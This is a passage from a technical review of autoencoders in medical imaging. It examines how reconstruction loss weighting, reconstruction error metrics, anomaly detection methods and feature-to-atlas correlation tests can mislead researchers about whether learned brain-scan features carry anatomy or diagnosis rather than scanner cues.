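From there, the researcher can raise and lower λ by factors of ten until reconstruction has almost no effect at one end and diagnosis starts to get worse at the other. The sweep should include λ = 0. Each value needs several runs from different starting weights, with the same data splits and the same set of starting weights for every λ.

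The researcher must choose λ without looking at the test scans. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 1 in their study of stroke on CT, *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, using a pilot run scored only on validation patients. They had decided to take the smaller value if the scores differed by less than 0.005, and they chose 0.1. This procedure protects the test set, but two values are a limited search.

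Choosing λ, the weight on the reconstruction loss, by validation score doesn't protect against shortcuts. If the validation scans come from the same hospitals as the training scans, the best-scoring λ may be the one that makes a scanner cue easiest for the classifier to use. Validation scans from hospitals not used in training are a better guide.

### Masked and noisy inputs

A plain autoencoder rebuilds a scan after receiving all of it, while a masked autoencoder receives only part of the scan and has to fill in the rest. *ProsMAE* (2026), which grades prostate cancer from tissue images, cuts each image into patches and hides 75% of them. The encoder processes the visible patches, the decoder predicts the hidden ones, and the loss measures only the error in those predictions. Because the network can't copy the hidden patches from its input, it has to learn how parts of an image relate.

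For the same reason, a good reconstruction may reflect knowledge of typical anatomy more than information about the patient. *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) describes a "reconstruction paradox" in which masked autoencoders rebuilt the joint space and bone contours of knee X-rays in fine detail with 60% of the image hidden, yet their features failed at grading the disease. The paper's explanation is that the networks had learned what a healthy knee looks like, whereas diagnosis depends on subtler signs such as small bony spurs.

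*Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) warns that masking can also hide the disease. If 75% of patches are masked at random, a lesion that fits inside one patch is completely hidden 75% of the time, and one that spans four patches about 32% of the time. The decoder then has no evidence of the lesion, and filling in healthy tissue often gives the lowest expected error.

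A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct a clean scan from a degraded one. *ProsMAE* combines this with masking to test whether added noise makes the features more robust to differences in scanner, blur and staining. The target is still the original image, so training still rewards the encoder for keeping any traces of the scanner, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. A scan of the same person from a different scanner would be a better target, but most data sets don't have one.

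A post-hoc decoder should normally use the classifier's features for the complete, clean scan. The classifier makes its diagnosis from that scan, and its features for a masked scan could be quite different.

### Losses that weight anatomy

MSE weights every voxel equally. The two hippocampi together occupy less than 1% of the brain, so a decoder can reconstruct them badly with little increase in MSE. Possible remedies include giving chosen regions more weight and penalizing errors in the anatomy directly.

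Wan, Jafrasteh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling*, do the latter with a segmentation network, a program that labels each voxel by tissue type. They freeze it and run it on both the original scan and the rebuilt one. For each voxel it returns a probability s of, say, gray matter in the original and a probability ŝ in the copy. A Dice score measures how far the two maps overlap:

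Dice = 2 Σ sᵢŝᵢ / (Σ sᵢ + Σ ŝᵢ)

The segmentation loss is 1 minus the average Dice score for gray and white matter, plus a term that penalizes voxel-by-voxel disagreement. The total loss is the ordinary reconstruction losses plus this segmentation loss multiplied by a weight, λ_seg. The segmentation network never changes, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the autoencoder.

Wan and colleagues trained the autoencoder without and with the segmentation loss (λ_seg = 0 and λ_seg = 1) under eight combinations of other settings. On test scans from ADNI, adding the loss raised the average Dice score for gray matter from 0.81 to 0.87 and reduced the error in its volume from 3.4% to 1.2%. The volume error for the fluid around and inside the brain fell from 18.5% to 4.3%, although the loss had not targeted fluid. They measured these results with a different segmentation program from the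 one used in training. That matters because the autoencoder could otherwise learn to produce images that score well on the training segmenter but are anatomically wrong.

This is good evidence that the loss improves the anatomy in the copy, but not that it improves diagnosis, because the system predicts how a brain will look years later and has no diagnostic head. The ordinary reconstruction losses also remain in the sum, and they still push the encoder to keep traces of the scanner. In joint training, such a loss makes the representation more likely to contain anatomy, so finding anatomy there afterwards is unsurprising. With a post-hoc decoder, the loss can train only the decoder, so it is a fairer test of whether the frozen features preserve tissue boundaries.

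Other losses reward preserving texture or edges. *Focus on Texture* (2025) argues that MSE blurs reconstructions and loses the fine texture that many medical diagnoses depend on. It replaces MSE with a loss that compares how often particular brightness values occur next to each other. Scanners also affect texture, so this loss may preserve the shortcut along with the disease. In a fetal ultrasound experiment in *Focus on What Matters* (2026), absolute difference within the region of interest preserved boundaries best at a hospital not used in training. An edge loss made the boundaries worse there, which the paper attributes to site-specific texture and noise.

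### The theory of supervised autoencoders

*Supervised autoencoders* (Le, Patterson and White, 2018) makes the best-known theoretical case for joint training, based on *uniform stability*. A training method is uniformly stable if replacing one of its t training examples and retraining changes the prediction loss on any new case by no more than a small amount β. Stable methods have similar error on training data and on new data. Le and colleagues proved that for joint training β shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

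The proof has several assumptions:

- The encoder, head and decoder are linear, and the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits.
- The training examples and the new cases come independently from the same distribution.
- The reconstruction loss is strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and does not change too steeply. Squared error meets both conditions within the fixed limits.
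- A change in the encoder that hardly affects reconstruction hardly affects prediction either.
- A small set of training examples represents the rest, so that a combination of them can approximate nearly any new case, and their reconstruction errors behave like those of the whole set.

The second assumption excludes the case that matters for shortcuts. The rule "scanner A means Alzheimer's" is perfectly stable in this sense, so the theorem applies to overfitting but not to shortcuts.

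Even there, the bound is weaker than it may sound. In the published NIPS reviews of *Supervised autoencoders* (2018), one reviewer pointed out that the bound doesn't necessarily imply better performance. The reviewer also asked what would keep the weights within fixed limits in practice, and said that reconstruction losses had done harm in some cases, though these are rarely documented.

Le and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction task usually improved performance. Accuracy on a set of 990 spoken vowels rose from 75% to 92% with one type of network, while on a physics data set with 5 million examples it barely changed. They conclude that the extra task never harms performance, but their results contain exceptions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training on both tasks did worse than training on classification alone when one of the networks had a small hidden layer.

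With a deeper network on the same photographs, they kept the reconstruction weight at 1 and tried classification weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The 0.01 weight, equivalent to λ = 100, worked best. Training an autoencoder first and a classifier afterwards gave only about 40% accuracy. *Self-Supervised Cross-Encoder for Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 study of brain disease, similarly found that classification suffered most when the other pretraining losses were removed and only reconstruction remained.

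### "Cleaner" patterns of brain activity

TRACE is a joint network for functional MRI, which records brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Task relevant autoencoding enhances machine learning for human neuroscience*, Orouji, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues kept the network simple because each person supplies little data. It has one hidden layer on either side of the bottleneck and a logistic regression classifier attached to the bottleneck. The loss is reconstruction error plus α times classification loss, so α corresponds to 1/λ.

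The researchers used recordings from 59 people who had each viewed 3,600 pictures of animals and objects in 40 categories. They trained a separate network for each person on about 2,400 voxels from a region that responds to objects. Classification accuracy was up to 12% higher with TRACE than with a standard autoencoder and two other compression methods.

They also call TRACE's representations "cleaner", and they measure this in two ways. *Reconstruction class specificity* is the average correlation between rebuilt patterns from the same category minus the average correlation between patterns from different categories. It peaked with a bottleneck of 30 numbers. At that size, they also calculated an effect size by dividing the difference between within-category and across-category distances by their standard deviation. The effect size in the bottleneck was 0.38 for TRACE and 0.12 for the standard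 autoencoder, and in the rebuilt patterns it was 0.14 and 0.09. With shuffled labels it fell to about zero, so TRACE doesn't separate the data into categories that aren't there.

"Cleaner" here means better sorted by label, and a shortcut can produce that sorting. Orouji and colleagues acknowledge that the dolphin pictures mostly had blue backgrounds, so a pattern that reflected only the color would count as clean. If the same measure were applied to the 1,000 brain scans, a network that discarded the anatomy and kept information about the scanner would score well. Shuffling the labels would not expose this shortcut either.

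Orouji and colleagues compared an autoencoder with and without a classifier, which shows what classification adds to reconstruction. A developer who wants to know what reconstruction adds to a classifier needs the same network with λ = 0 as the baseline.

### Joint training on medical data

Some biomedical studies come closer to that baseline. Gille and colleagues compared their joint network with its encoder alone on urine samples from people with and without lung cancer. The joint network was 82.6% accurate, and the encoder alone was 78.2% accurate. They also forced many of the joint network's weights to zero, which may account for part of the gain. *Deeply Supervised Multi-Task Autoencoder for Biological Brain Age estimation* (2025) found that adding a decoder to a network that predicts age from brain MRI reduced the network's error. The paper takes this as a sign of more anatomically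 meaningful features, but less overfitting would have the same effect.

Ghosal and colleagues found no benefit. They added noise to CT slices and trained networks to detect slices with stroke damage. One network classified the noisy slice directly. The other first passed it through a U-Net and was trained with a loss that combined denoising error and classification error. Over five pairs of runs, average precision (a ranking score suited to rare positives) was 0.861 for direct classification and 0.840 for joint training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.063 to 0.019, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss or a small gain. The test set had only 10 patients. The joint network also had a U-Net in front of the classifier rather than a decoder on a shared encoder, so the experiment changed more than λ.

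None of these experiments compares λ = 0 with a positive λ at an outside hospital. Ghosal and colleagues did use an external data set, but only for older networks that they had not trained jointly. The nearest evidence comes from *DALE-CT* (2026), which used a different auxiliary task, training chest CT networks to predict detailed maps of abnormalities and anatomical structures. This improved classification on scans from the original source but not on external data. Reconstruction could turn out differently, but a gain at the training hospitals does not guarantee one elsewhere.

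A direct test would use the same encoder, head, patients and starting weights for every run and change only λ. The researcher would choose λ on some withheld sites, then compare its AUC with that of λ = 0 on the other withheld sites. If the joint network does better at the new sites but not at the old ones, it may be relying less on site-specific cues. But it may just be less sensitive to blur and noise, so the researcher would still have to change the suspected cue and see whether the diagnosis changes.

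## Measuring reconstruction error and judging whether it is low

Researchers usually summarize a decoder's reconstruction error in one number, regardless of how they attach the decoder. Gorriz and colleagues, for example, report a mean squared error (MSE) consistently below 0.01 on gray-matter maps and call this very low. If the values in a map run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per voxel, a tenth of the full range. Whether that is low depends on where the errors are and how well a much simpler method would do.

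### What the common measures ignore

Unlike the MSE, the mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

Suppose one copy is wrong by 0.02 in every voxel, while another is wrong by 0.2 in 1% of voxels and perfect elsewhere. Both have an MSE of 0.0004. The MAE is 0.02 for the first copy and 0.002 for the second, so the second scores ten times better on MAE, even if all its errors lie in the one structure that the disease affects. Neither measure depends on which voxels contain the errors.

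Many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. It restates the MSE in decibels, relative to the largest possible voxel value L:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE)

With a maximum intensity of L = 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels. *Image Thresholding* (2026) points out that PSNR, like the MSE it is computed from, penalizes equal deviations equally wherever they occur. Both also depend on how the researcher scaled the images. Halving every value in the scan and the copy divides the MSE by four without making the copy any better, so an MSE can't be interpreted without knowing the intensity scale.

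The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images window by window. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of a window in the scan and the copy, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and σ₁₂ the covariance, then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the researcher averages the scores over all windows. SSIM accounts for local patterns, which MSE ignores. However, *M3-Score* (2026) cites evidence that SSIM underestimates blurring and can miss local structural errors. SSIM is also sensitive to slight displacements that hardly affect image quality, according to *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of eye imaging.

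The empty space around the head can distort SSIM too. In a window with a mean brightness of 0.5, adding 0.05 to every voxel lowers the score from 1 to about 0.995. In a completely black window, the same change lowers it to about 0.04 (with the usual c₁ of 0.0001). The same brightness shift can therefore give a high or low average score, depending on how much background the researcher includes.

A newer measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), compares the features that a pretrained network computes from each image. It matches human judgments of ordinary photographs better than SSIM does, but the network is usually trained on photographs, so LPIPS may work poorly on scans.

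These measures can rank models in opposite orders. In *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) added artificial patches to healthy brain scans and measured how well several autoencoders restored the tissue underneath. A variational autoencoder, which keeps its codes close to a simple random distribution, had a much lower MSE than a plain autoencoder (4.4 against 17.6 on their scale), but a worse LPIPS (44.3 against 29.3) because its images were blurry. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) warns that no metric of this kind is sensitive to every type of artifact and that the lack of a standard may lead to "metric-picking". Researchers can guard against this by choosing their measures before they see the results.

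### Two hippocampi and a scanner offset

The hippocampi contribute little to the MSE because they occupy so few voxels. For example, Gorriz and colleagues' grid of 121 × 145 × 121 has 2,122,945 voxels. If each voxel is 1.5 mm wide, its volume is 3.375 mm³, and two hippocampi totaling 7 cm³ fill about 2,074 voxels, or about 0.1% of the grid.

Suppose a copy is perfect except for an error of 0.2 throughout both hippocampi. This is a large error. Where a healthy voxel has a value near 1, it is the difference between healthy tissue and tissue that has lost a fifth of its gray matter. The resulting MSE is

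0.2² × 2,074 / 2,122,945 ≈ 0.00004

which is under half a percent of a 0.01 threshold. Now suppose the hippocampi are perfect, but the copy misses a scanner offset of 0.05 in every voxel. The MSE is 0.05² = 0.0025, about 64 times as much.

An encoder trained to reduce the MSE can therefore lower it far more by encoding the offset, which takes a single number, than by encoding the state of the hippocampi.

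The ratio depends on which voxels enter the average. Gorriz and colleagues describe their loss as effectively limited to gray matter. If gray matter fills 650 cm³, or about 193,000 voxels, the hippocampal error contributes about 0.0004, or 4% of the threshold, and the offset contributes about six times as much. Segmenting the scan into tissue types removes most simple brightness shifts, so a uniform offset is more realistic for raw scans than for gray-matter maps. Differences between scanners can still change how much gray matter the software measures.

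### How much the bottleneck compresses

A larger code makes a low reconstruction error easier to reach, and this network compresses its input only sevenfold, to 64 × 16 × 19 × 16 = 311,296 values.

Smoothing makes reconstruction easier still. Before training, Gorriz and colleagues blurred their maps with a filter that spreads each point into a blob 8 mm wide at half its height, so voxels 1.5 mm apart have very similar values. A method with no learning could store the blurred map's value every 4 mm and interpolate between these points. This would restore the map almost exactly from about 112,000 numbers, roughly a third as many as the network's code contains. A low error on such maps is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about brains.

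### What to compare the error with

The simplest baseline is the average training scan, offered as the "copy" of every patient. It contains no information about the individual, but it can come close because preprocessing has already warped all the brains to one template. The researcher can express the improvement over it as a skill score:

skill = 1 − MSE of the decoder / MSE of the average scan

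A perfect reconstruction has a skill of 1, and one no better than the average scan has a skill of 0. If the decoder's MSE is 0.003 and the average scan's is 0.004, the skill is only 0.25, although both errors are well under 0.01. The reconstructions fail to capture three quarters of the squared difference between patients' scans and the average scan.

When the data come from several scanners, a decoder can raise its skill score by reproducing only the differences between scanners. Suppose the average scan, used as the baseline, has an MSE of 0.0065, with 0.004 from anatomical differences and 0.0025 from scanner offsets. A decoder that reproduces only the offset has a skill of 1 − 0.004/0.0065, or 0.38, without reproducing anything particular to the patient's brain. Using a separate average for each scanner as the baseline prevents this.

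A stronger baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns along which the training scans vary most and describes each scan by how much of each pattern it contains. The tutorial *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) explains that PCA has the lowest squared reconstruction error on the data it was fitted to among linear methods that use the same number of values. *PCAE* (2026) notes that an autoencoder with only linear layers is closely related to PCA. If a nonlinear autoencoder does not reconstruct scans better than PCA at the same code size, its extra complexity has not improved reconstruction.

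PCA on whole scans may not be able to match the network's code size, because it yields at most one component fewer than the number of training scans. The 818 scans in Gorriz and colleagues' data set would give at most 817 components, while the network's code has 311,296 values. The researcher can instead divide the grid into blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, padding the edges, and run PCA on the blocks, keeping 64 components for each. This gives 16 × 19 × 16 blocks and as many values as the network's code. If the network's error is barely lower than that of block PCA, the compression of small neighborhoods is enough to explain the network's low error.

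Deep networks can outperform PCA. *Compressed representation of brain genetic transcription* (2023) compared PCA with autoencoders on maps of gene activity in the brain, testing how well they reconstructed unseen data and predicted other brain properties. It concluded that the only defensible reason to prefer PCA was its accessibility.

For a post-hoc decoder, the most informative baseline is an untrained encoder, because random filters can preserve much of an image. The researcher gives a copy of the encoder random weights, freezes it, and trains a new decoder on its output with the same data and settings. If the two decoders reach similar errors, the accurate reconstructions come from the network's design and the decoder's training, so they are not evidence that learning to diagnose made the encoder keep anatomy.

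Each comparison needs three sets of scans: those used to train the decoder, scans of new patients from the same sites, and scans from new sites. A rise in error from the first set to the second suggests that the decoder has fitted peculiarities of its training patients. A further rise at new sites may come from different scanners or patients. The baselines will usually also do worse there, so the researcher should recalculate their errors on each set, with PCA fitted only to the training scans. The researcher can calculate a new scanner's own average from a separate group of patients scanned on it.

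### Errors by region, diagnosis and scanner

A brain atlas, which assigns each voxel to a named region, lets the researcher calculate the error and the skill score for the hippocampus separately from the rest of the brain. Gorriz and colleagues use an atlas with 116 regions. Measuring each region's volume in the scan and in the copy also helps. A good decoder should preserve the differences between patients, so the two volumes should correlate strongly across patients.

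The direction of the error also matters. A decoder that pulls every reconstruction toward the average brain will make a shrunken hippocampus too large and a healthy one too small. Across a balanced group these errors can cancel, leaving a mean volume error near zero. Reporting the signed error separately for each diagnosis reveals this bias.

The error then has to be reported for each combination of diagnosis and scanner, because a difference due to one can look like an effect of the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, scanner A supplied 450 of the 500 Alzheimer's scans and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Suppose the MSE is 0.006 on scanner A and 0.003 on scanner B, whatever the diagnosis. The average is then 0.0057 for Alzheimer's scans and 0.0033 for healthy ones. The entire difference comes from the scanner, but a reader who saw only these two averages could conclude that diseased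 brains are much harder to reconstruct. A table with all four combinations would show that the error depends only on the scanner. It should also give the number of patients and a confidence interval for each combination, since the smallest groups contain only 50 scans.

### Error as a sign of disease

Some researchers want a high reconstruction error, provided that it occurs in the right place. They train an autoencoder only on healthy scans, expecting it to fail on a tumor or other lesion and fill in healthy tissue instead. The difference between scan and copy, called the residual, should then mark the lesion:

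aᵢ = |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

Voxels whose reconstruction error exceeds some threshold count as abnormal. Experts have outlined the lesions in several public data sets, so researchers can check directly whether the error is higher in diseased tissue.

Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, did better than most of these networks with a very simple method that required no training on healthy brains. They used FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which many lesions look bright. They adjusted the contrast of each scan, marked everything brighter than a threshold as abnormal, and discarded specks smaller than 20 voxels. The table gives the Dice score against the expert's outline, at the best threshold for each test set.

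| Test set | Brightness threshold | Best deep method compared |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis (MSLUB), most of the brain | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| Multiple sclerosis (MSSEG2015), most of the brain | 0.431 | 0.342 |
| Multiple sclerosis (MSLUB), four slices | 0.613 | 0.465 |
| White-matter lesions (WMH), four slices | 0.557 | 0.441 |
| Brain tumors (BraTS), four slices | 0.738 | 0.759 |

The threshold performed slightly worse on tumors. On MSLUB, its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes performance over all thresholds, was 0.271, compared with 0.275 for the best network. Meissen and colleagues took the networks' scores from earlier papers instead of retraining them, and some of the preprocessing differed, which could matter for the closer results. Even so, the networks added little to the brightness already visible in the scan. Neither approach suits Alzheimer's disease,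 where the main visible change is shrinkage. The researchers say that voxel-by-voxel residuals cannot detect it reliably.

A second study, *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* (Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues, 2022), explains much of the failure. The researchers pasted discs of uniform brightness into brain slices from healthy young adults. They first used the original healthy slice, slightly blurred, as the "reconstruction", to simulate an autoencoder that removes every lesion perfectly and whose only fault is a lack of sharpness. Detection still dropped steeply for discs with brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, which covers most brain tissue. Blurring creates errors at the borders between tissues, and these can be larger than the error at a disc that resembles the tissue it replaces. A threshold low enough to catch the disc then also marks healthy borders.

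Texture made no difference to detection. When the researchers shuffled the pixels inside a patch, destroying all its structure, detection was about as poor as for a flat disc of average brightness.

When the researchers gave real autoencoders the slices with discs in them, the models with lower reconstruction error tended to locate the discs less well, because they copied the discs too. Whether a low error is good therefore depends on the purpose of the decoder. An anomaly detector should not reproduce the lesion, but a researcher who wants to know whether a representation contains the lesion wants a faithful copy.

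### Better metrics, denoising and diffusion

One response is to replace the residual with another measure of reconstruction error. In *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI with Model and Metric Ensembles*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024) found that LPIPS and the contrast component of SSIM detected artificial discs better than other measures. Combining both measures and two trained models gave an AUPRC of 0.66. On a wider set of artifacts, small local ones were harder to detect than those affecting the whole image. All the artifacts were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to disease.

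Another approach is meant to cancel the decoder's ordinary errors. For brain scans, *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) compares a "healed" reconstruction with an ordinary one, rather than with the original scan, to reduce noise that depends on the scanner and protocol.

A denoising autoencoder may remove lesions just as it removes noise. Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, trained these networks on lesion-free images and found that coarse, blotchy noise worked well but noise that varied from pixel to pixel worked badly. The method reached a Dice score of 0.773 on brain tumors, according to a review by Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*. The threshold for that score was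 chosen on the test data, and the training slices treated as healthy came from tumor patients' brains.

The same kind of network did worse on T1 scans, where lesions are often not bright. It detected 90 of 171 local abnormalities in Bercea and colleagues' test, and only 31% of the cases with enlarged ventricles, a common sign of brain shrinkage. Their own model, whose encoder is also trained to give a scan and its copy similar features, detected 147 of the 171 and all the enlarged ventricles. They counted an abnormality as detected if the model marked at least 10% of the box an expert had drawn around it, which is a lenient standard for locating disease. Still, the result shows that a reconstruction method can detect some structural changes that residuals from earlier autoencoders missed.

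Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths. To look for disease, the researcher adds a moderate amount of noise to a scan and lets the model remove it step by step, hoping to get a healthy version of the same brain. *CADD* (2025) presents such a model as an improvement on autoencoders, whose copies are blurry and have high errors even for healthy scans.

These newer methods have a qualified lead in the broadest direct comparison so far. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained eight methods on nearly 3,000 healthy scans and set each threshold on separate validation data. Disyre, a diffusion-inspired method that learns to remove artificial lesions, performed best overall. Its Dice score was 0.645 for tumors on T2 scans, but 0.172 for multiple sclerosis on T2 and 0.109 for white-matter lesions on T1. The benchmark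 did not include a plain brightness threshold as a baseline, so it does not show how much of the tumor score requires a model of healthy anatomy.

Reconstruction error depends strongly on things other than disease. For stroke, Disyre scored 0.432 on scanners represented in training and 0.384 on unfamiliar ones. When Frotscher and colleagues compared groups with similar amounts of damage, most reconstruction methods still did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners if the lesions were large. In healthy people, all eight methods marked more tissue as abnormal as age increased, and more in men than in women. Most methods did about as well with 92 training scans as with the full set.

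Mahé and colleagues reach a similar view after reviewing 33 studies available by December 2025. The scores of autoencoders, diffusion models and other designs overlapped so much that no design was clearly better, and none matched networks trained on outlined tumors, which now routinely exceed a Dice score of 0.90. Ten of the 28 studies that reported Dice scores chose the threshold on the test data, which inflates the scores. The review also lists newer measures with separate scores for preserving healthy tissue and correcting the abnormal part. These address a weakness of the residual, but the reviewers still consider the evidence insufficient for routine clinical use.

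*Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the residual as useful for locating abnormalities but less reliable as a score for the whole image, because its size depends on both the disease and the reconstruction quality. Looking at the features instead of the residual does not necessarily help. When Bercea and colleagues plotted the features of their best model, the scans formed one cluster for each of the two scanners, and healthy and diseased brains were close together within each cluster.

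## Testing whether the learned features carry anatomy and diagnosis

An autoencoder may reconstruct scans better than simpler methods, but this does not show what its features represent. To find out, researchers usually correlate the features with the amount of tissue in named brain regions and check whether the features differ between patients and healthy people. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, did both with the gray-matter maps described earlier.

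Their 818 maps came from ADNI, one per person. Of these people, 229 were cognitively normal, 188 had Alzheimer's disease, and 401 had mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia). In 149 of the 401, the impairment later progressed to Alzheimer's. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder, without giving it the diagnoses, for each comparison: normal versus Alzheimer's, normal versus stable impairment, normal versus progressing impairment, and all four groups together.

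Each encoder has three layers, and the last one produces the representation. Even that layer outputs 311,296 numbers, so the researchers reduced each layer's output to three components. They then correlated every component with the average gray matter in each of 116 atlas regions.

### Correlations between features and regions

A correlation can be statistically significant and still very weak. With n people, it is significant at the usual 5% level if its size exceeds roughly

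1.96 / √n

For 300 people, the threshold is a correlation of about 0.11. Gorriz and colleagues point out that this explains only about 1.2% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation.

Larger samples make even weaker correlations significant. *Breaking the norm* (Wiegert, Marty-Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) related features of brain scans to symptoms of depression, anxiety and heavy drinking in about 29,000 people in Germany and 25,000 in the UK. Its supplement lists correlations as small as 0.017 that remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A correlation that small explains about 0.03% of the variance.

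The number of tests is also a problem. Three layers, three components and 116 regions give 1,044 correlations for each comparison. Even if no component were related to any region, about 52 correlations would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Gorriz and colleagues therefore also use a stricter test, statistical agnostic regression, which accounts for both the size of the effect and the number of comparisons.

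A stricter test does not help when a correlation is real but unspecific. People with large heads tend to have more gray matter everywhere, so a feature that measures only overall size will correlate with every region. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with total gray matter, and hippocampal volume has a correlation of 0.7 with it. The feature and the hippocampus can then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 without the feature containing anything specific to the hippocampus. The partial correlation removes the shared part:

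(r_fh − r_ft × r_ht) / √((1 − r_ft²)(1 − r_ht²))

Here f is the feature, h the hippocampus and t total gray matter. With these numbers it is zero.

Wiegert and colleagues adjusted for such influences. A network turned each scan into 256 features, and the researchers used linear regression to remove the parts that age, sex, scanning site and head size could predict. They then trained an autoencoder on the adjusted features of healthy people and measured how far each person's features differed from their reconstruction. These differences were again associated with age and sex, so the researchers adjusted a second time, after which only one weak association with sex remained. Adjusting the input once is therefore not enough, and researchers should test for associations with age, sex and site after every step.

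They also regressed each feature on 99 brain volumes to measure how much ordinary anatomy could explain. The volumes explained a median of 22% of the variance in the features linked to symptoms. This is more informative than a list of significant regions because it also shows how much the volumes leave unexplained. The other 78% could be finer anatomy, noise, or scanner effects that a linear adjustment misses. The researchers therefore call their maps of important regions heuristic.

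### Projections fitted with the diagnosis

Gorriz and colleagues condensed the features with four methods: PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and partial least squares (PLS). Both t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and place similar scans close together. Only PLS uses the diagnosis, looking for the combination of features that varies most closely with it.

For each component and region, the researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could separate the groups. They counted the region as significant if an upper bound on the classifier's error was below 0.5, the error rate of guessing. The table gives the number of significant regions out of 116, with the range across layers and components.

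| Projection | Alzheimer's vs normal | Progressing impairment vs normal | Stable impairment vs normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0–116 | 0–107 | 0 |
| t-SNE | 53–74 | 18–33 | 1–11 |
| UMAP | 68–83 | 12–56 | 0–3 |
| PLS | 116 | 116 | 116 |

The PLS row is the least informative because, with 311,296 features and a few hundred people, some combination of features will separate almost any two groups, even random ones. Gorriz and colleagues attribute the PLS result to overfitting, although they still describe PLS as outperforming PCA in their conclusion. A researcher can check for overfitting by fitting the projection on some people and applying it to others, or by shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the whole procedure, including the PLS step. If shuffled diagnoses also give 116 significant regions, the original count is no evidence that the features reflect disease.

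In the PCA results for Alzheimer's against normal, the first two components gave 116 significant regions in every layer, while the third gave three regions in one layer and none in the others. The hippocampus and the visual cortex are unlikely to carry the diagnosis so equally. More likely, all 116 tests share the same component, which separates the groups almost regardless of the region paired with it. The 116 significant results would then be a single finding about that component rather than separate evidence about each region.

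PCA's result of zero for stable impairment is weak evidence that the features lack information about it. The first three components capture the largest differences between brains, which may come from head size or age, and they could miss a subtle effect of disease.

With t-SNE, 63 of the 1,044 pairings were significant for the same comparison, and a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 52. The tests are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it leaves little reason to interpret individual regions. The regions included several parts of the cerebellum and the left auditory cortex, but neither hippocampus. Gorriz and colleagues cite earlier studies that link some of them to Alzheimer's disease. Since the disease eventually affects much of the brain, one could probably find similar studies for some regions in a random selection.

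### Which regions predict the reconstruction error

Gorriz and colleagues also looked for the regions that account for the reconstruction error. For each diagnosis, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each person's total error from the gray matter in the 116 regions. They then ranked the regions with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and suggested that the top regions could be biomarkers.

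A ranking of this kind describes the forest, so it means little unless the forest can predict the error for people outside its training set. The researchers don't report how well it does this. The rankings also appear unstable. For patients with Alzheimer's, the autoencoder trained on two groups and the one trained on all four had no top-four regions in common, although both rankings describe patients from the same group of 188. The hippocampus was not in the top four for any diagnosis in any comparison.

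Overall brain size could produce such rankings too. The maps preserve differences in volume, and the error is squared. If one person has 10% more gray matter everywhere than another, and the autoencoder makes the same proportional error on both, the first person's MSE is 21% higher. Any region whose volume tracks whole-brain volume will then help predict the error. Adding head size and total gray matter to the forest's inputs would show whether the regions improve the prediction beyond what overall size explains.

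Measuring the error inside each region is more direct. Pinon, Dojat and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Subtle Anomaly Detection Based on Auto-Encoders Latent Space Analysis*, did this for 124 people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease and 54 healthy people. All the scans came from the same scanner model, and the researchers took care to balance age and sex. They trained an autoencoder on healthy brains, calculated the percentage of voxels in each region with unusually high error, and tried to identify patients from that percentage. Their score was the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). Guessing would score about 0.5.

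The median score was around 0.65 for the whole brain but only 0.5 to 0.6 for deep structures such as the substantia nigra, where Parkinson's disease kills nerve cells. Pinon and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test group, so even a useless measure would score slightly above 0.5. The reconstruction error therefore separated the groups a little, but hardly at all in the structures the disease is known to damage. Scoring the encoder's features directly did no better than using the error.

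### From low error to "diagnostically relevant"

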